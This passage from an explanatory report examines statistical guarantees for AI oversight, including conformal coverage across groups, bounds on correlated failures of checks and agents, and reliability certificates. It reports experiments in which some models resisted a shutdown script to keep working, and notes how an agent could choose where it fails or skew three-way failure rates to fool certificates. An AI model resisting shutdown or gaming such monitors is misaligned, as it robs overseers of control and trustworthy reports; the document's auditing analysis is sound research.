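But the guarantee is an average over all cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

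Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Earlier researchers proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the distribution. If no two patients are exactly alike, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for each of them must give almost all of them ranges of infinite average length, because past cases can't rule out that a new patient responds quite differently from similar patients.

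Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee that covers every group above a certain size. There is a crude way to achieve it, because misses within a group can't outnumber misses overall:

P(miss | group) ≤ P(miss) / P(group)

If a method's ranges miss 0.5% of all patients, they miss at most 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of patients, even if every miss falls in that group. It has been proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions, so keeping misses to 5% in every group that large requires ranges wide enough to cover 99.5% of all patients.

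For shutdown, this suggests a test that needs no list of categories. A failure is a situation that should have ended in shutdown but did not. If at most one situation in 20,000 is a failure, then any group that makes up a thousandth of all situations has a failure rate of at most 5%. About 60,000 situations without a failure would establish this for all such groups at once. Because the limit applies to failures rather than shutdowns, the agent can't make up for a missed shutdown with a needless one. But only a nearly faultless agent would pass, and auditors must be able to recognise failures.

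Guarantees become more practical when someone names the groups beforehand. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that achieves exactly the chosen coverage in every group on a finite list, even if the groups overlap. It relies on some added randomness. Without the randomness, coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by at most

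(number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × P(group))

where *n* is the number of past cases. With 20 groups and 10,000 cases, the excess for a group that makes up a tenth of the population is at most two percentage points. With 1,000 groups and a million cases, the formula sets no useful limit for a group that makes up a thousandth. The method may then reach its target there by including almost every answer, much as overseers could satisfy a minimum shutdown rate by pressing the button in almost every rare situation.

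A rule about harmful nights also needs groups defined by whether a night was harmful, which people may learn only later. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups defined by the true answer as well as by the model's inputs.

### What happens to rare categories

Average coverage can hide large differences between classes. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) applied the standard method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a target of 90% coverage. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets contained the right answer for 99.2% of flamingo images and only 50.8% of water jug images.

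A separate threshold for each category would correct this if there were enough data. At a 90% target, a category with fewer than nine past cases has to go into every set, because there are too few cases to justify leaving it out. Even with ten cases, there is an 11% chance that the category's true coverage is below 80%.

The problem gets worse when many categories are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses photographs of 1,081 plant species from a plant identification app, again with a target of 90% overall.

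| How the method sets its threshold | Average species per set | Species covered at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, with scores adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

A person can check two or three suggestions, but a list of 780 species is useless. The adjusted method is a good compromise, although it still neglects 180 species.

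Another compromise is to guarantee the average of the categories' coverage rates, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) shows how to do this. On photographs of 330 plant species, with a target of 95%, the method's prediction sets contained 4.4 species on average, compared with 263 when each species had its own guarantee. Users can also give some categories more weight, so a shutdown rule could weight situations by how much harm they could cause.

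A weighted average still lets good results in some categories offset failures in others. With 1,000 equally weighted categories and a target of 90%, 100 categories could fail completely and the target would still be met if the other 900 never failed. Botanists may accept this because plants don't try to avoid being recognised, but an agent may be able to choose where it fails. None of these guarantees would hold if the agent changed its behaviour after the auditors had collected their data.

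### Combining the rates of separate parts

Auditors often know how reliable each part of a system is but not how the parts behave together. They can still use the Fréchet bounds to draw some conclusions from the marginal probabilities alone.

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps all succeed, when each succeeds 99% of the time | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
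| Three checks all miss a problem, when each misses 1% of problems | 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |

All ten steps succeed together at least 90% of the time. The probability is lowest when no two steps ever fail on the same occasion. It is slightly higher if the steps are independent, and higher still if they tend to fail together.

If three checks each miss 1% of problems and all miss the same ones, the second and third add nothing. The combined miss rate is then 1%, which is 10,000 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Adding more checks with the same miss rate doesn't lower this worst-case rate.

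Measuring checks in pairs helps. If auditors find that both checks in each pair miss the same problem once in 10,000 cases, all three can't miss it more often than that. This limit is a hundred times lower than 1%, but still a hundred times higher than the one in a million estimated by assuming the checks are independent.

### Certificates without independence

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) turns such measurements into a certificate for systems of several AI agents. Each agent has a contract, a set of rules that ordinary code can check. The certificate is a lower limit on how often all the agents satisfy their contracts.

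The marginal probabilities alone often don't rule out a zero probability that all the agents succeed together. For *m* agents, the Fréchet lower bound on that probability is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/*m* or less, as with four agents that each succeed 75% of the time.

To improve on this, the method records which agents succeed on the same missions. It then calculates confidence intervals for how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if the data allow, how often each group of three does. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true rates. A linear program then finds the lowest rate at which all the agents could succeed together under any joint distribution that fits the intervals. If the intervals contain the true rates, the true joint distribution is one of those considered, so the true rate of joint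 success can't be below this minimum. The method assumes that missions are independent draws from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about how the agents' failures depend on each other.

In a test with four copies of one model and 717 missions, all four succeeded on 53.3%. The linear program gave a certified minimum of 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were added. Counting the missions on which all four succeeded would give a minimum of about 50%, so the linear program is useful mainly when nobody has run the whole system together.

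A common alternative is to fit a copula to the pairs and calculate the rest from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this can fail badly. They constructed two joint distributions for three agents, with identical success rates for every agent and every pair. All three agents succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first and 33.0% in the second. The copula they fitted is correct for the first but gives the same answer for the second, because the pairs are identical. On data from the second, a lower limit that should have been right 95% of the time was right in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data moved the limit closer to the wrong estimate. The linear program's limit was right in all 1,600 trials across both distributions.

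An agent could produce this kind of error deliberately if it can change how often three events occur together without changing how often any two of them do, as in the earlier example of harmful nights without backups.

They also offer a certificate for overseers who watch results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good. Stopping this way makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The overseers start with one imaginary dollar and bet part of it on the success of each mission, at odds that would be fair if the system only just met the required standard. They issue the certificate if they reach $20. If the chance of success on the next mission, given all earlier results, never exceeds the standard, they will reach $20 at most 5% of the time, no matter when they choose to stop. In simulations, the highest rate of false certificates was 4.7%.

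Both certificates apply only to the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that the auditors tested, so upgrading a model voids them. The linear program also doubles in size with each added agent, which makes a system of 50 agents too large to check.

### How often do models fail together?

Evidence that language models make the same mistakes has been accumulating since 2025. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong.

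| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, though, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The figures also don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same question, which matters more for a pair of checks.

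A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to that. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement was error.

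Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is zero for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers, including their mistakes, become more alike. They found that the mistakes of leading models grow more similar as the models become more capable.

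They also asked nine models to judge answers from other models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one.

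Both studies compare models that already differ in many ways. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead changed one agent at a time. In their main experiment, one agent passed its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial missions, and ordinary code checked both agents' results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a small model. The second ran Mistral Small or one of two other models, with 6,000 missions for each.

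| Second agent's model | Both failed, as a share of missions on which either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | about 780 |
| A different model from the same company | 74% | about 130 |
| A model from a different company | 79% | about 110 |

Two agents running copies of the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. Both failed on 36.3%, close to the Fréchet upper bound of 37.2% and well above the 14.6% expected if they had failed independently. When the first failed, the second succeeded only 8% of the time.

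Giving the two agents different models weakened the association between their failures, but choosing models from different companies made no reliable further difference. Joint failures can rise even when the association weakens. The replacement from the same company was a less capable model that failed on about half of all missions, and both agents failed on 38.2%, slightly more than with two copies of the same model. This replacement also often failed alone, which lowers its share in the middle column and makes the replacement from a different company look worse by comparison. The odds ratio doesn't depend on the marginals in this way, and its values for the two replacements are too close to tell apart.

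Some of the joint failures may have happened because the first agent passed on bad work. But in another arrangement, where agents ran the same model without seeing each other's output, both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed. Stronger models fail less often but can still fail together. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two missions. Bad work passed on by the first agent could explain much of this result.

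These experiments show that auditors shouldn't multiply the miss rates of several models without first measuring how often the models miss the same things. None of the experiments measures whether models overlook the same dangerous plans.

### How much one shutdown rate can hide

Shutdown tests show how much a rate can depend on details of the situation. Thorstad describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

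Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The average of these rates is about 25%, which is not close to any model's rate. A clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4's resistance at 67%, while telling the model that this took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

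In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked more closely at what the models understood. Thorstad reports that when they told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request problems, the resistance to shutdown disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models why they were being shut down, even though the reason was replacement by a more capable system. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions rather than a settled aim of staying on.

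Tests by Biyani and colleagues that separated genuine shutdown requests from fake ones showed that newer models still vary. To check a joint constraint, one must know which such distinctions to record. In the maths experiments, it mattered whether the model knew how to comply, and a single resistance rate would not have revealed this however many trials the researchers ran.

Thorstad adds that none of the models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments would have caused significant harm by continuing. The experiments therefore don't show how models behave when continuing would cause such harm, which is the case that matters most for a shutdown button. Any estimate for that case has to assume that models behave as they do when solving maths problems.
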